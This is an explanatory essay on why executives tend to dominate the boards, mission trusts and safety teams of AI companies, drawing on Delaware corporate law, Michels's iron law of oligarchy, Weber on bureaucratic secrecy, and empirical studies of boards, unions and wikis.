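# Why executives dominate boards and safety staff in AI companies

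## Boards, trusts and safety teams in AI companies, and their rights to information

Companies that develop advanced AI systems, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, have set up several kinds of body to oversee their executives. Each has a board of directors, which can ordinarily dismiss the chief executive. Some also have a nonprofit or a trust that appoints directors to protect the company's stated purpose. Within the companies, teams of employees test AI systems for dangerous abilities. Boards, nonprofits and trusts often rely on the executives they oversee for information, for access to staff and for decisions about which questions to put before them.

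Executive dominance means that executives in practice settle matters that a board or other overseer has the formal right to decide or check. A small example comes from the facts alleged in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 Delaware Supreme Court case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. In February 2016 Blue Bell's board voted to split the posts of chief executive and chairman, both of which Paul Kruse held. Kruse objected and threatened to resign as chief executive. The board still had the formal right to decide, but it voted again, and all but two directors chose to give him both posts back.

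### The governing bodies

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets most of the rules. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board either manages the company's business or directs the people who do. In most large companies, the chief executive and other officers run the company day to day, and the directors meet periodically to set direction, approve large transactions and choose or replace the officers. Outside directors, who are neither executives nor employees, usually have other work.

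A board can delegate almost any of its powers to a committee, with exceptions such as changing the bylaws, but Section 141(c) of Delaware's corporation law requires every member of the committee to be a director. A "safety committee" of employees who are not directors is therefore not a board committee and has none of the board's legal powers.

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* defines this as a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* notes that there is little case law on what this balancing requires. In a recent ruling, the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate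 disputes, held that these directors need not seek the highest price for stockholders to the exclusion of the public benefit, according to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026).

This lets directors weigh safety against profit, but only weakly obliges them to do so. Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing requirement (in a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less), and they lose if the directors' decision was informed, disinterested and one that a person of sound judgement could approve. The requirement to be informed matters because directors get much of what they know about a model from the executives.

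A mission entity is a nonprofit or trust that appoints company directors to protect the company's stated purpose. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, compares the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints every director of the operating company, with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can abolish. A mission entity has no exact equivalent of a company's stockholders. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries who could sue negligent trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that the company and its larger stockholders can apparently sue the trustees, but that stockholders have little reason to sue them for failing to stop the company from taking a profitable risk.

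Safety staff are the employees who evaluate, research or manage the risks of a company's AI systems. Delaware's corporate statute gives them no specific role. Their authority comes from company policy, and their managers decide their pay and promotions.

### From test results to approval

Companies differ in how they approve a new model for release, but the Three Lines Model, a standard scheme from risk management, gives the outline. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies it to AI companies. Under this model, the people who build and sell a product are responsible for its risks. Risk specialists support and challenge them. Internal auditors, who answer to the board and not to senior management, check whether the whole arrangement works. Schuett argued for adding such auditors partly because leading AI developers did not seem to follow best practice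 in risk governance. Without internal auditors, the staff who challenge a release and the executives who describe it to the board may belong to the same chain of command.

Suppose a research team finishes training a model. Safety staff test whether it can help someone break into computer networks or make a weapon, and whether its safeguards withstand attacks by a determined user. They write up the results, including the doubts and disagreements that such tests usually leave. A manager condenses the write-up for the chief executive, who weighs it against the launch date, the cost of delay and what competitors are doing. The chief executive then decides whether to release the model, hold it back or add safeguards. A board committee may see a summary before or after the launch. The full board hears from the committee, and the mission entity hears from whoever briefs it. Section 141 does not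 require the board to vote on the release. The board may reserve the decision for itself or leave it to the executives.

Executives can come to dominate this process through three channels. The most obvious is the information that overseers receive. By the time the results reach a director, forty pages may have become one slide, which may omit that two of the testers thought the safeguards inadequate. This is an example of information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not.

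Rules about who may speak to directors also affect what they learn. A tester who believes a slide is wrong can complain up her reporting line, the chain of managers above her, but that chain leads to the executive who approved the slide. Whether she goes to a director instead depends on the company's rules and on how much she is willing to risk.

Agenda control is the power to decide which questions reach a decision-making body, when, and with which options. Whoever has it can determine whether the board decides on a release or is only told about it, whether the board has a month or an evening to consider it, and whether the options include a six-week delay or only yes and no.

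The channels can operate separately, since a board may receive every document and still have no time to read them, or together, as they did at Morgans Hotel Group in 2013. In *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, the judge, Laster (2013), described how Jason Kalisman, a director on the committee examining the company's strategic options, asked what was going on and was told that nothing was in the works. On a Friday the company's lawyer emailed him notice of a board meeting the next day to approve a deal that would transfer a Miami Beach hotel to firms under another director's control. Eleven documents totaling 385 pages came with the email, and more arrived that evening. At two o'clock on Saturday the committee formed a subcommittee of everyone except Kalisman, and at half past four the board approved the deal despite his vote against it. Fellow directors did most of the excluding, with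 help from the company's lawyer, but a chief executive who prepares the board's papers could use much the same methods.

### What a director may see

Kalisman went to court and largely won, because a Delaware director's right to information is very broad. Under section 220(d) of the Delaware Code, any director may examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to that position. If the company refuses, it must prove that the purpose is improper. Laster quoted earlier rulings that call the right "essentially unfettered in nature", and held that a company cannot choose which directors receive which information. Even confidential legal advice to the board belongs to all its members.

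He recognised three limits on a director's access to such legal advice. Directors may have agreed to a restriction in advance. The board may openly appoint a special committee with its own lawyers, and the committee can keep their advice to itself. And once a director and the company are plainly adversaries, the director can no longer expect to share the company's lawyers. The second limit is the most likely to matter in ordinary business, because it lets a majority lawfully keep legal advice from a fellow director as long as the board appoints the committee openly.

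Section 220(d) is broad, but it covers only records. Its text gives a director no right to question an engineer or put an item on the agenda, so it bears on only one of the three channels. A director must also suspect that a document exists before asking for it. Enforcing the right takes time, too. Kalisman obtained his ruling eighteen days after the board had voted, which is quick for a court but slow for a director who needs records before a product launch.

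The law also gives directors a reason not to investigate further. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. Companies would be hard to run without this protection, because an outside director cannot rerun a week of security tests. But it also covers directors who accept the executives' summary in good faith, even though their job is to check the executives.

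### The duty to have a reporting system

A duty named after *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the Court of Chancery, limits that protection. ACC Docket's *Managing Caremark Risks* explains that directors can be liable for bad faith if they fail to establish an adequate system for information and reporting, or if they have one and ignore its warnings. The *Caremark* court called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

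The Blue Bell case gave the duty some force. In early 2015, tests by the company and state health officials found listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in Blue Bell's plants and products. Management received the results, but the board did not discuss listeria when it met on 19 February, the day of one of the positive tests. People fell ill in two states and three died. A stockholder sued. The complaint, which the Delaware Supreme Court had to take as true at that stage, alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring management to pass on safety reports.

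The lower court had dismissed the claim because executives reported regularly to the board on operations, so in its view the stockholder was really complaining that the system worked badly. The Supreme Court disagreed and let the case go on. It called food safety "essential and mission critical" for an ice-cream company and found it fair to infer that the board had no system for monitoring it, in a passage reproduced in *A Director’s Duty of Oversight after Marchand in “Caremark” Case* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022).

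Applied to AI safety, the Blue Bell ruling would require only that a board "try" (the word that the law firm Skadden (2019) picks out) to keep itself informed. Directors would have wide discretion over the design of the reporting system. A board that hears a safety report every quarter has probably met the standard, even if the executives who want to launch the model wrote the whole report. The court also spoke of a company's central *compliance* risks, and Blue Bell had food-safety statutes to comply with. It is much less clear whether the duty covers a model that is dangerous but breaks no law.

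In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also have a duty of oversight, within their own areas. According to the law firm Morris James, an officer breaches this duty only by *consciously* ignoring warning signs or consciously failing to make a good-faith effort to set up a way of detecting them. Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non Director Corporate Officers* describes an obligation to report credible warning signs upward. That means up the chain of command, so a head of safety who tells the chief executive has arguably met this obligation, even if the board never hears of it.

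### Trustees, advisers and employees

A director has a legal right to information. An adviser who is not a director has only the rights granted by their contract, and a trustee of a mission entity who is not a director has only those granted by the trust agreement and any promises the company has made. Anthropic's trust agreement was not public when *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* was published.

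A trust that owns shares, as Anthropic's does, may also be able to get information as a stockholder. Section 220 of the Delaware Code counts any holder of record of stock as a stockholder and gives stockholders a right to inspect records, though a much narrower one than a director's. The stockholder must make a sworn demand, show a proper purpose and describe the records sought. Since an amendment of March 2025, those records have been limited to formal documents such as minutes and the papers that went to the board. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) notes that informal email is "noticeably absent". A court can order more only on clear and convincing evidence that the stockholder needs it. If executives kept a test result from the board, the papers that went to the board will not contain it. Laster mentioned a better route, which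 is that a stockholder is generally entitled to whatever its representative on the board knows. But that holds only where everyone understands the director to be the stockholder's representative, and a director whom a trust elects may not be one.

Employees generally have no right to inspect company records. Section 220 gives that right to stockholders and directors, and an employee who owns shares could inspect only the same narrow list of records as any other stockholder. Safety staff see the information they need for their work, which may be a great deal. So employees tend to have the facts and directors have the right to ask for them, with executives between the two in the chain of command.

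Explanations differ for why directors so often follow the executives despite that right. One is that any large organisation concentrates power in its leaders, because running it takes skill and continuity that members or part-time overseers cannot match. Critics of corporate boards argue instead that managers influence who becomes and remains a director, which gives directors reason to be agreeable. An economic account holds that becoming informed takes effort, so whoever does it gains real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, even when someone else holds the formal right to decide. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* emphasises the influence of employees and business partners who have a stake in future profits and whom the company needs to keep. There is also a case that executives should prevail, because they know the business and must guard its secrets, and because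 overseers with no stake in the outcome may, as Fried and Reiter warn, damage the mission they were appointed to protect.

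## The case that organisation itself concentrates power in leaders

The oldest of these explanations attributes weak oversight to size and specialised work, and does not assume bad faith. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911), excerpted as *Oligarchy*, that every organisation tends towards oligarchy, or rule by a few. Scholars call this claim the "iron law of oligarchy". Most of his evidence came from the German Social Democrats, whose party he was active in from 1902 to 1907. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) describes it as the first socialist party in the world with a million members.

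The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* describes his hypothesis as one about organisations committed to democratic values. The Social Democrats were a demanding test of it because they elected their officials and could in principle remove them at any time. If officials escaped control even there, overseers in other organisations have reason to worry that they could lose control too.

### How delegates become leaders

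Michels first argues that a large party needs delegates, because ten thousand members cannot meet often enough to run it, and no speaker could make himself heard if they did. At first the members control the delegates closely. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to be elected, and written authority signed by every member before he could negotiate with employers. The accounts were open to everyone, partly so that any member could learn enough bookkeeping to take over. Some early English trade unions chose their delegates by rotation or by lot.

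Such arrangements fail as the work gets harder. Delegates have to understand law and public finance, so they can no longer be chosen by lot, and the organisation hires full-time officials. The officials' tasks multiply until nobody outside the office can follow them all. Michels writes that "the rank and file must content themselves with summary reports" and with an occasional committee of inquiry. He stresses that this happens without any special change in the rules. Officials get used to settling important business alone, and they gain the authority that formally still belongs to the members.

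Officials also pick up skills that the members lack. Those who sat in parliament learned to control the agenda by timing motions well, wording questions ambiguously before a vote, and making simple matters so technical that only they could follow them. Leaders also had influence over the party's newspapers, and they pressed colleagues whom they suspected of rebellion to give up independent journals and publish in the official ones.

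By this stage the members depend on their leaders. Michels wrote that "the leader's principal source of power is found in his indispensability". People with day jobs cannot quickly replace an experienced official, and dismissing a famous one would discredit the party. A threat to resign is therefore very effective. In 1864, after a change was proposed to the rules of the General Association of German Workers, its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, told the members he would leave unless they protected him from such friction. They expelled the critic. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned their seats in a quarrel with their own rank and file over the general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them.

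Finally, leaders act to keep their positions. In some German localities, they took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress, and the members seldom objected. When party and union leaders could not suppress a new Young Socialist movement, they took charge of it through a committee on which they outnumbered the Young Socialists two to one.

Michels concluded that the principal cause of oligarchy was "the technical indispensability of leadership", more than the leaders' wish to consolidate their position or the members' gratitude and passivity. He summarised his argument as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." If he was right, replacing a self-serving chief executive with a conscientious one would do little to strengthen the board's control, because the new one would soon be just as hard to check and to replace.

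### Weaknesses in Michels's evidence

Michels knew the party from inside and had many examples, some with figures. Of the 141 students he counted at the party's Berlin training school in 1910–11, 52 already had established jobs in the labour movement, 49 got one as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual work. This fits his view that officials form a class of their own. Even the Jacobin article, despite its critical title, accepts that large parties at least tend to come under the control of their professional staff.

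But his evidence was mostly examples. In the book's central chapters, he did not compare large parties with small ones on any common measure, or count the leaders who lost. He also attributed part of the effect to national character, claiming that Germans had an unusual instinct for discipline. If so, the German party was an extreme case and a poor basis for a law about every organisation.

A bigger problem is how he handled contrary evidence. When leaders gave way to their members, he read it as a tactic for holding off younger rivals. When Ruhr miners went on strike in 1905 against the wishes of their union's leaders, he called it a misunderstanding, because the leaders had threatened a strike for months and the miners had believed them. Both readings may have been correct, but a theory that can explain a successful revolt as easily as a failed one gives little help in predicting when overseers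 will keep control. Later researchers had to find that out by other means.

### Weber on secrecy

In Michels's account, leaders know more than members because of the work they do. Max Weber, the German sociologist who influenced him, thought that officials also widen the gap on purpose. In a passage quoted in Healy's *Official Secrets* (2006), Weber distinguished knowledge that comes from technical training from knowledge that comes from holding office, which consists of facts and files that nobody else has. An outsider can match the technical knowledge by hiring an expert, but even the best expert does not know what is in the files.

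*Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after Weber's death, describes how officials protect this advantage. In the translation Harper's published as *Weber* (2009), bureaucracies try to increase their superiority by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. Weber accepted that some secrecy has a sound practical reason, but he thought officials extend it far beyond those cases. In his example, officials fight parliament's attempts to gather expert knowledge by its own means, such as a right to hold inquiries, because they prefer "a poorly informed and hence a powerless legislature". He added that they prefer this only so far as parliament's ignorance suits their own interests, so officials who need money or a new law will explain themselves at length.

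Weber was generalising from the German state and does not test the claim in this passage, but it applies to companies more easily than most of Michels's argument. Weber (1922), in *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, describes bureaucracy as creating a distinct group of officials in both business offices and public service, and the passage in Healy likens official secrets to commercial ones. Appointing technically qualified directors to an AI company's board provides only one of Weber's two kinds of knowledge, because a director who is an excellent machine-learning researcher may still not know what last week's tests found.

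AI companies also have good reasons for confidentiality, since competitors and hostile governments want their models. This makes self-serving secrecy hard to recognise from outside. One rough test is who doesn't get the information. Fear of competitors explains why a company withholds a test result from the public, but it is a much weaker explanation for executives withholding that result from a director who is already bound to keep it confidential.

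### A test on 683 wikis

Shaw and Hill (2014) tested Michels's law in *Laboratories of Oligarchy* using wikis, websites that volunteers write and edit together. From the 76,473 wikis hosted by the company Wikia, they took the top 1% by number of contributors, dropped those with corrupted data, and followed the remaining 683 week by week from their founding to April 2010. Wikis are an interesting test because they lack some of the practical limits in Michels's argument. A wiki's formal leaders are its administrators, who can delete pages and block people, and a wiki can add any number of them at no cost.

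Shaw and Hill hypothesised that as a wiki gained contributors, it would become less likely to appoint new administrators, its administrators would do more of the editing on pages that set policy, and they would undo more edits by experienced contributors. They used the undone edits as a rough measure of how far the leaders' interests had diverged from the members'. To exclude vandals, they counted only contributors with at least five surviving edits and no more than a quarter of their edits undone.

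All three hypotheses held up after controls for each wiki's age and level of activity, but only one effect was noticeably large. Shaw and Hill estimate that a wiki with twice as many contributors had about 14% lower odds of adding an administrator in a given week. The other two effects are tiny. The study's text gives increases of 3% and 5% for every 1% rise in the number of contributors, but its reported coefficients imply 0.025% and 0.045%, so even doubling the number of contributors would mean increases of only about 2% and 3%. Shaw and Hill say these effects amount to fractions of an edit per week.

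Undoing an edit also shows only that two people disagreed about a page, which is weak evidence that administrators were serving themselves. Some wikis in the sample looked much more democratic than others. In an earlier case study of Wikipedia, Konieczny found many factors that prevented or slowed the growth of oligarchy. Together, the wiki studies support a weak tendency toward oligarchy with many exceptions, rather than an iron law.

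### Unions that escaped or changed course

The most famous exception is the International Typographical Union, the union of American printers. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in *Union Democracy* (1956), using its history, its election records and interviews with members in New York. Two organised parties had competed for the union's top offices for decades, and incumbents did lose elections. They wanted to know why opposition had survived there when it had died out in most other unions.

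Much of the answer lay in the printers' social life. Many worked at night and spent their free time with other printers, in clubs and sports teams that the union's leaders did not run. There they talked union politics and learned to organise. Shaw and Hill summarise the finding as a culture of participation that cut across levels of authority and experience. The local branches were also quite independent, so people out of favour with the national leaders could still hold office somewhere. Officers earned little more than working printers, so they lost little by returning to the trade after a defeat and had less reason to cling to the job.

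These conditions prevented the later steps in Michels's chain. The printers' union had full-time officers with expert knowledge, like any other large union. But it also had an organised opposition with its own reasons to find out what the officers were doing and tell the members, and with people ready to take over. The study cannot settle which of the conditions were necessary, since it covers a single union, chosen because it was so unusual.

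Scholars had long treated American unions as standard examples of Michels's law, with cautious goals and methods, yet some had recently turned to radical ones. *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy* (Voss and Sherman, 2000) compares local unions in northern California to explain how this happened. According to a summary by Voss for the Scholars Strategy Network (2013), locals changed when a crisis disrupted them, activists with a perspective from outside the local joined it or rose within it, and the parent union (the "international") kept supporting change. Locals needed all three, even where the new leaders came from within.

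These locals reversed the drift in goals and tactics, but that drift is only half of Michels's complaint. A union can become more militant without giving its members more say. Part of the push for the reversal also came from higher up in the same organisation.

The United Auto Workers also changed its leaders, after a push from outside. ZNetwork's *No Union Democracy, No Union Revitalization* recounts that a single faction controlled the union for more than seventy years. In 2020 the union's settlement of a criminal complaint with the US Department of Justice led to a referendum, in which 64% voted to elect the top officers directly. The members then promptly voted the faction out, which they had evidently been willing to do before but could not do under the old voting system.

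### What carries over to a company

Employees do not elect a company's chief executive, so safety staff have no vote to lose. Executives give them orders because companies work that way, and this is no evidence for Michels. OnLabor's *Democracy in the Union Movement* contrasts corporations, which are hierarchies, with American unions, which a 1959 federal law requires to elect their officials by secret ballot.

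The theory applies to executives and the bodies above them. The board or mission entity has a formal right of control, as the party's members do, and the executives are in the position of the party's officials.

The first step of Michels's argument applies only partly to boards. Ten directors can easily meet in one room, so they don't have to delegate because of their numbers, as the Social Democrats did. They delegate because they meet only a few times a year and the work is too specialised to follow from a distance. Michels made this argument too, and it is stronger than the argument from numbers for a company whose products only its own staff can fully test.

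Expertise and control of communication give executives power over directors in almost the same way that they gave Social Democratic leaders power over their party. Directors are worse off than the Social Democrats in one respect, because a company can start with confidentiality agreements and a reporting line that runs through the executives. The Social Democrats argued in newspapers and at open congresses, and their leaders had to work to bring dissenting writers into line. Executives also gain power from being hard to replace, as Blue Bell's board showed when it gave in to Paul Kruse's threat to resign. An AI company's chief executive may be even harder to replace if investors and senior researchers would leave with him.

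Unlike the parties Michels studied, AI companies do not have leaders elected by members, so much of his psychology does not apply to them. He described party members as grateful to their leaders, easily moved by a good speaker and mostly glad that somebody else was doing the work. But one director's attention can make a great deal of difference on a board of eight, while one member's makes none in a party of a million. A Delaware director also has a much stronger right to see records than most party members had. The theory therefore gives less reason to expect passivity from directors than from party members. If directors are passive anyway, the cause is probably something else, such as how they got their seats.

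The lack of elections also removes a check on executives. Michels's leaders worried only about a new leader who could win over the members. A rival to a company's executives has no electorate to appeal to and needs the board's support instead, but the board knows potential challengers mostly through the executives.

Michels's point about goals is harder to apply to AI companies. *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* describes how a party's small elite comes to treat the party as an end in itself rather than a means to revolution. Investors in an ordinary company want it to grow from the first day, so it has no earlier purpose to lose. A nonprofit parent is closer to Michels's case, because its directors could come to treat the company's success as the purpose they were appointed to protect.

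### What the theory predicts for an AI company

Michels held that leaders' power grows in direct proportion to the size of their organisation. If he was right, an AI company's overseers would lose control as the company grows, even if its charter stayed the same. Directors who once talked to researchers would come to rely on summaries, and executives would make decisions that used to go to the board and report them afterwards. Comparing minutes and board papers from different years could show whether this had happened.

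If Weber is right, executives will be fairly relaxed about giving overseers more reports, which executives write themselves, but will resist letting overseers have their own staff, their own experts or direct access to employees, even if those people would be bound to secrecy. If executives readily agreed to such access and kept to it when the findings were embarrassing, that would count against Weber.

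The union studies suggest that giving overseers a new formal right will change little by itself. It should matter more where they also have a source of information that executives do not control, someone capable of taking over, and support from outside the company. Regulators or courts might provide that support, as the Justice Department did for the car workers.

Evidence against the theory as a whole would include a large AI company whose board regularly overrules its executives on launches they care about, or one that carries on after its board permanently removes the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within days. The most telling evidence would be two developers of similar size, doing equally technical work, whose overseers differed widely in how much they knew and decided. Organisation alone could not explain that difference,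 so the rules on access and appointment would need examining.

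## The case that managers control the boards meant to oversee them

Michels thought that members lose control of their officials, and writers on American business reached a similar conclusion about shareholders. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, studied the 200 largest American companies outside banking. They argued that shares in many of these companies were spread among so many small shareholders that none had the votes, or enough reason, to oppose management. Managers proposed the candidates for the board and collected the shareholders' votes, so in practice they picked their own supervisors. This challenged the traditional view, described by Dallas in *Two Models of Corporate Governance*, that shareholders own the company, elect its directors and may expect it to serve their interests alone.

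This argument fits some AI companies better than others. If a founder holds most of the votes, he is both manager and owner, so dispersed ownership does not explain his power. At the other extreme, a nonprofit parent has no owners who might notice if its directors stopped overseeing the executives.

### What directors told researchers

Berle and Means explained how managers came to choose the board, but said less about how boards behaved. Myles Mace, a professor at Harvard Business School, interviewed chief executives and directors for *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971). According to Henke's *Involving the Board of Directors in Strategic Planning* (1986), Mace reported that the typical board took no part in setting objectives, strategies or policies. Mace also found that directors seldom asked probing questions.

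Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver used questionnaires and interviews with a large sample of public-company directors for *Pawns or Potentates* (1989). They concluded that directors were closer to pawns of the chief executive than to the potentates the law intended. In *America's Changing Corporate Boardrooms* (2013), Lorsch recalls that the typical board met six times a year for about a day, and that most directors had other full-time jobs. Directors got their information mainly from executives who reported to the chief executive. They thought it improper to criticise him in a board meeting or to discuss the company among themselves when he was not there. Malenko reports that 49% of directors in the 1989 survey felt inhibited about taking a minority position, partly because they feared looking uninformed.

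This work gave rise to managerial hegemony theory, the view that executives normally dominate corporate boards. Lorsch's explanation is that a board can't threaten to fire the chief executive over every disagreement, so its most practical source of power is solidarity. Few chief executives will resist for long if every director supports a decision. But directors who won't talk without the chief executive in the room will struggle to find out whether they agree.

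Most of this evidence is self-reported, so it can overstate or understate managers' control. In Henke's study of more than 225 companies, most chairmen said their boards had no part in strategic planning, but he later found that in practice the boards did. Lorsch also cautions that managers who controlled the information were not necessarily withholding it on purpose.

### How chief executives influence a board

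A chief executive can gain influence over a board by helping to choose its members. Lorsch and MacIver found that the chief executive often had the most important voice in filling an empty seat, which left new directors feeling beholden to him. The management scholars James Westphal and Ithai Stern later surveyed 760 outside directors at 300 American companies. According to the publisher Emerald, they found that directors who ingratiated themselves were more likely to win further board seats, and those who monitored executives were less likely to. *Keeping Directors In Line* (Westphal and Khanna, 2003) found that when directors helped to reduce a chief executive's control at one company, directors elsewhere then treated them more coldly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director of OpenAI, later testified that he waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with the chief executive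 before acting against him.

Social pressure of this kind works best in a business elite whose members keep meeting one another. *Corporate board 'interlocks' lead to managerial entrenchment* (Ciciora, 2016) describes research by Richard Benton suggesting that such connections helped managers keep control of listed companies through 2006. But Chu and Davis (2016) found that companies' preference for well-connected directors weakened in the 2000s and the "inner circle" at the centre of the network of directors disappeared. Westphal's findings about social pressure may therefore describe large American companies less well than they once did.

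In Lorsch and MacIver's period, the chief executive of almost every company also chaired the board, so he set the agenda, divided up the time and could choose whether to encourage a director to speak. By 2009, 37% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index had separated the two posts, up from 20% ten years earlier. A separate chair can add items to the agenda and protect time for them, but she still depends on the executives to tell her about problems she has not heard of.

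Board papers that arrive late or run very long also weaken directors, as they did at Morgans Hotel Group. There is little systematic evidence on board papers, so it is hard to tell whether that case was a rare abuse or a common one that happened to reach court. Lateness alone is weak evidence of bad faith. An AI company's safety tests may finish only days before a planned launch, so even an honest executive would have to send the results late. Whether the launch date could move matters more than when the papers arrived.

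Executives can also decide how many options the board sees. The best evidence comes from *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013; a 2011 version gives many of the details), which uses the full minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover one year at each company and record 2,459 issues across 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. In about 99% of decisions, management presented a single option, which directors could accept or reject.

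The boards didn't even get a yes-or-no vote on some of the most important choices. When one of the companies had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive kept the board informed about the candidates, chose one himself and then explained his choice to the directors as an update. They voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

Directors were partly responsible for this. Some asked for alternatives, but they usually wanted management to say clearly which one it preferred. When one board was asked to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions, it refused for months and told the people in dispute to agree on one. Directors who meet rarely may not want to make a choice they feel unable to judge.

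Chief executives also try to win over individual directors. In *Board games*, Westphal (1998) combined company records with a survey of chief executives and outside directors at 221 large and medium-sized American corporations. When a board became formally more independent of management, its chief executive tended to do more to ingratiate himself with directors and persuade them. These efforts offset the effect of the extra independence on corporate strategy and on the chief executive's pay. The finding is correlational, and persuasion is sometimes a matter of good argument. Still, because chief executives adapt, it is a problem for anyone who wants to fix boards by changing only their composition.

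A chief executive's private conversations with directors are more effective when the directors don't know one another's views. *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence* (Westphal and Bednar, 2005) examines companies that were performing badly. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's summary of the paper's survey of outside directors at more than 200 companies, directors tended to keep their doubts to themselves when nobody else was voicing any, and each took the others' silence for support. A chief executive who has spoken to every director separately may be the only person who knows how many of them are worried.

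A board could get around much of this by talking to managers further down the company, so it matters a great deal who controls those contacts. In the Israeli companies, the chief executive attended virtually every board and committee meeting, so a manager who wanted to correct him there would have had to do it in front of him. When one company's operating figures got much worse, its chief executive stopped reporting them to the board.

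### Questions that never reach a vote

Voting records show little of these methods. "Two Faces of Power" (1962), an article about city politics by the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, explains why. It was a response to scholars who measured power by studying actual decisions. The best known, Robert Dahl, studied whose proposals succeeded in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven.

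Bachrach and Baratz agreed that winning such a contest is a form of power, but argued that people also have power when they can shape values and procedures so that only questions harmless to them come up for decision. They called this "nondecision-making" in a paper the next year. Someone who studies only the decisions will miss it, and may conclude that nobody was dominant because the contests that took place were fair.

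Suppose a chief executive expects that the board would demand a two-month delay if it voted on releasing a new AI model. He can treat the release as an operational matter and tell the directors about it the following week. He avoids the delay without overruling anyone, and the minutes would show that the board agreed with management on everything it considered.

The difficulty is that countless questions never reach any board, most of them for innocent reasons. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of nondecisions confuses covert control, in which somebody deliberately keeps a question off the agenda, with a general bias in an organisation's habits and values, which may keep the question away without anyone intending it. He also thought that ordinary analysis of decisions could do everything the new concept did.

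Agenda control still matters despite Debnam's objection, which suggests what evidence to look for. Keeping an item off an agenda is a decision, and it can leave evidence, such as a director's request that the chair refused or an earlier draft of the agenda that included the item. Without such evidence, a missing item is only a reason to investigate. If a board has never discussed a model's release because everyone assumes that releases are management's business, the remedy is a rule that reserves the decision for the board, since replacing the chief executive would probably leave the assumption in place.

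### What the minutes show about agreement

The boards of the Israeli companies departed from management's proposals, wholly or partly, in only 2.5% of their decisions, and rejected them outright in 0.9%. They departed from proposals in just 1% of decisions on business matters, compared with 4.5% on personnel and benefits. About three-fifths of the issues before the boards were updates that needed no decision, and only 1% of all issues concerned strategy.

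Directors did ask for more information or a further update on 8% of issues, though the figure ranged from 1% at one company to 21% at another. They took some initiative of their own on 8.1%. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach call the boards "active monitors", partly because in 63% of meetings the directors did at least one of these things or departed from management's proposal. That figure overstates how active the boards were, because an average meeting dealt with about six issues, and the directors did none of the three on roughly four issues out of five.

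Boards also put effort into some odd subjects. One spent two meetings on which employees should get a company car and what type, compared its policy with other companies' and wrote a new one. In general, boards made requests and took initiative most often on audit, purchasing and personnel.

However, the minutes often record directors disagreeing before a vote and the minority then voting with the majority. Only 2.5% of votes were not unanimous. A unanimous vote may therefore follow an argument in which directors got some of what they wanted, or one in which they gave in. At two of the companies, the board thought the chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One board made him prepare a smaller budget. At the other company, the chief executive said that interfering with his budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved it unchanged, which would look like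 agreement to anyone who saw only the vote.

These companies are an interesting test of managerial hegemony theory because their chief executives lacked two of the usual means of control. Government ministers appointed the directors, and the law barred the chief executive from chairing the board or sitting on it. The boards still received only one option at a time and nearly always approved it. So chief executives can get their way on most decisions without choosing the directors or chairing the board.

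The directors may have deferred for other reasons. They earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, and their reappointment did not depend on how well they or the company did. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect boards with stronger financial incentives to be more active. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also could not see what chief executives and directors said to each other outside meetings. The data would not show a proposal that management withdrew after a difficult phone call, or a promise that won a director's vote.

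### Stronger boards since 1989

Boards have changed a good deal since Lorsch and MacIver studied them, and many directors wanted the change. Lorsch recounts that during the 1990s many American boards began to meet without the chief executive, gave independent directors control over new appointments and chose a leader other than the chief executive. The search firm Korn/Ferry reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Winds of Change Blow Through Boardrooms* that a 1995 survey of more than 1,000 directors and chairmen found boards formally reviewing their chief executives and taking a greater lead in choosing their successors.

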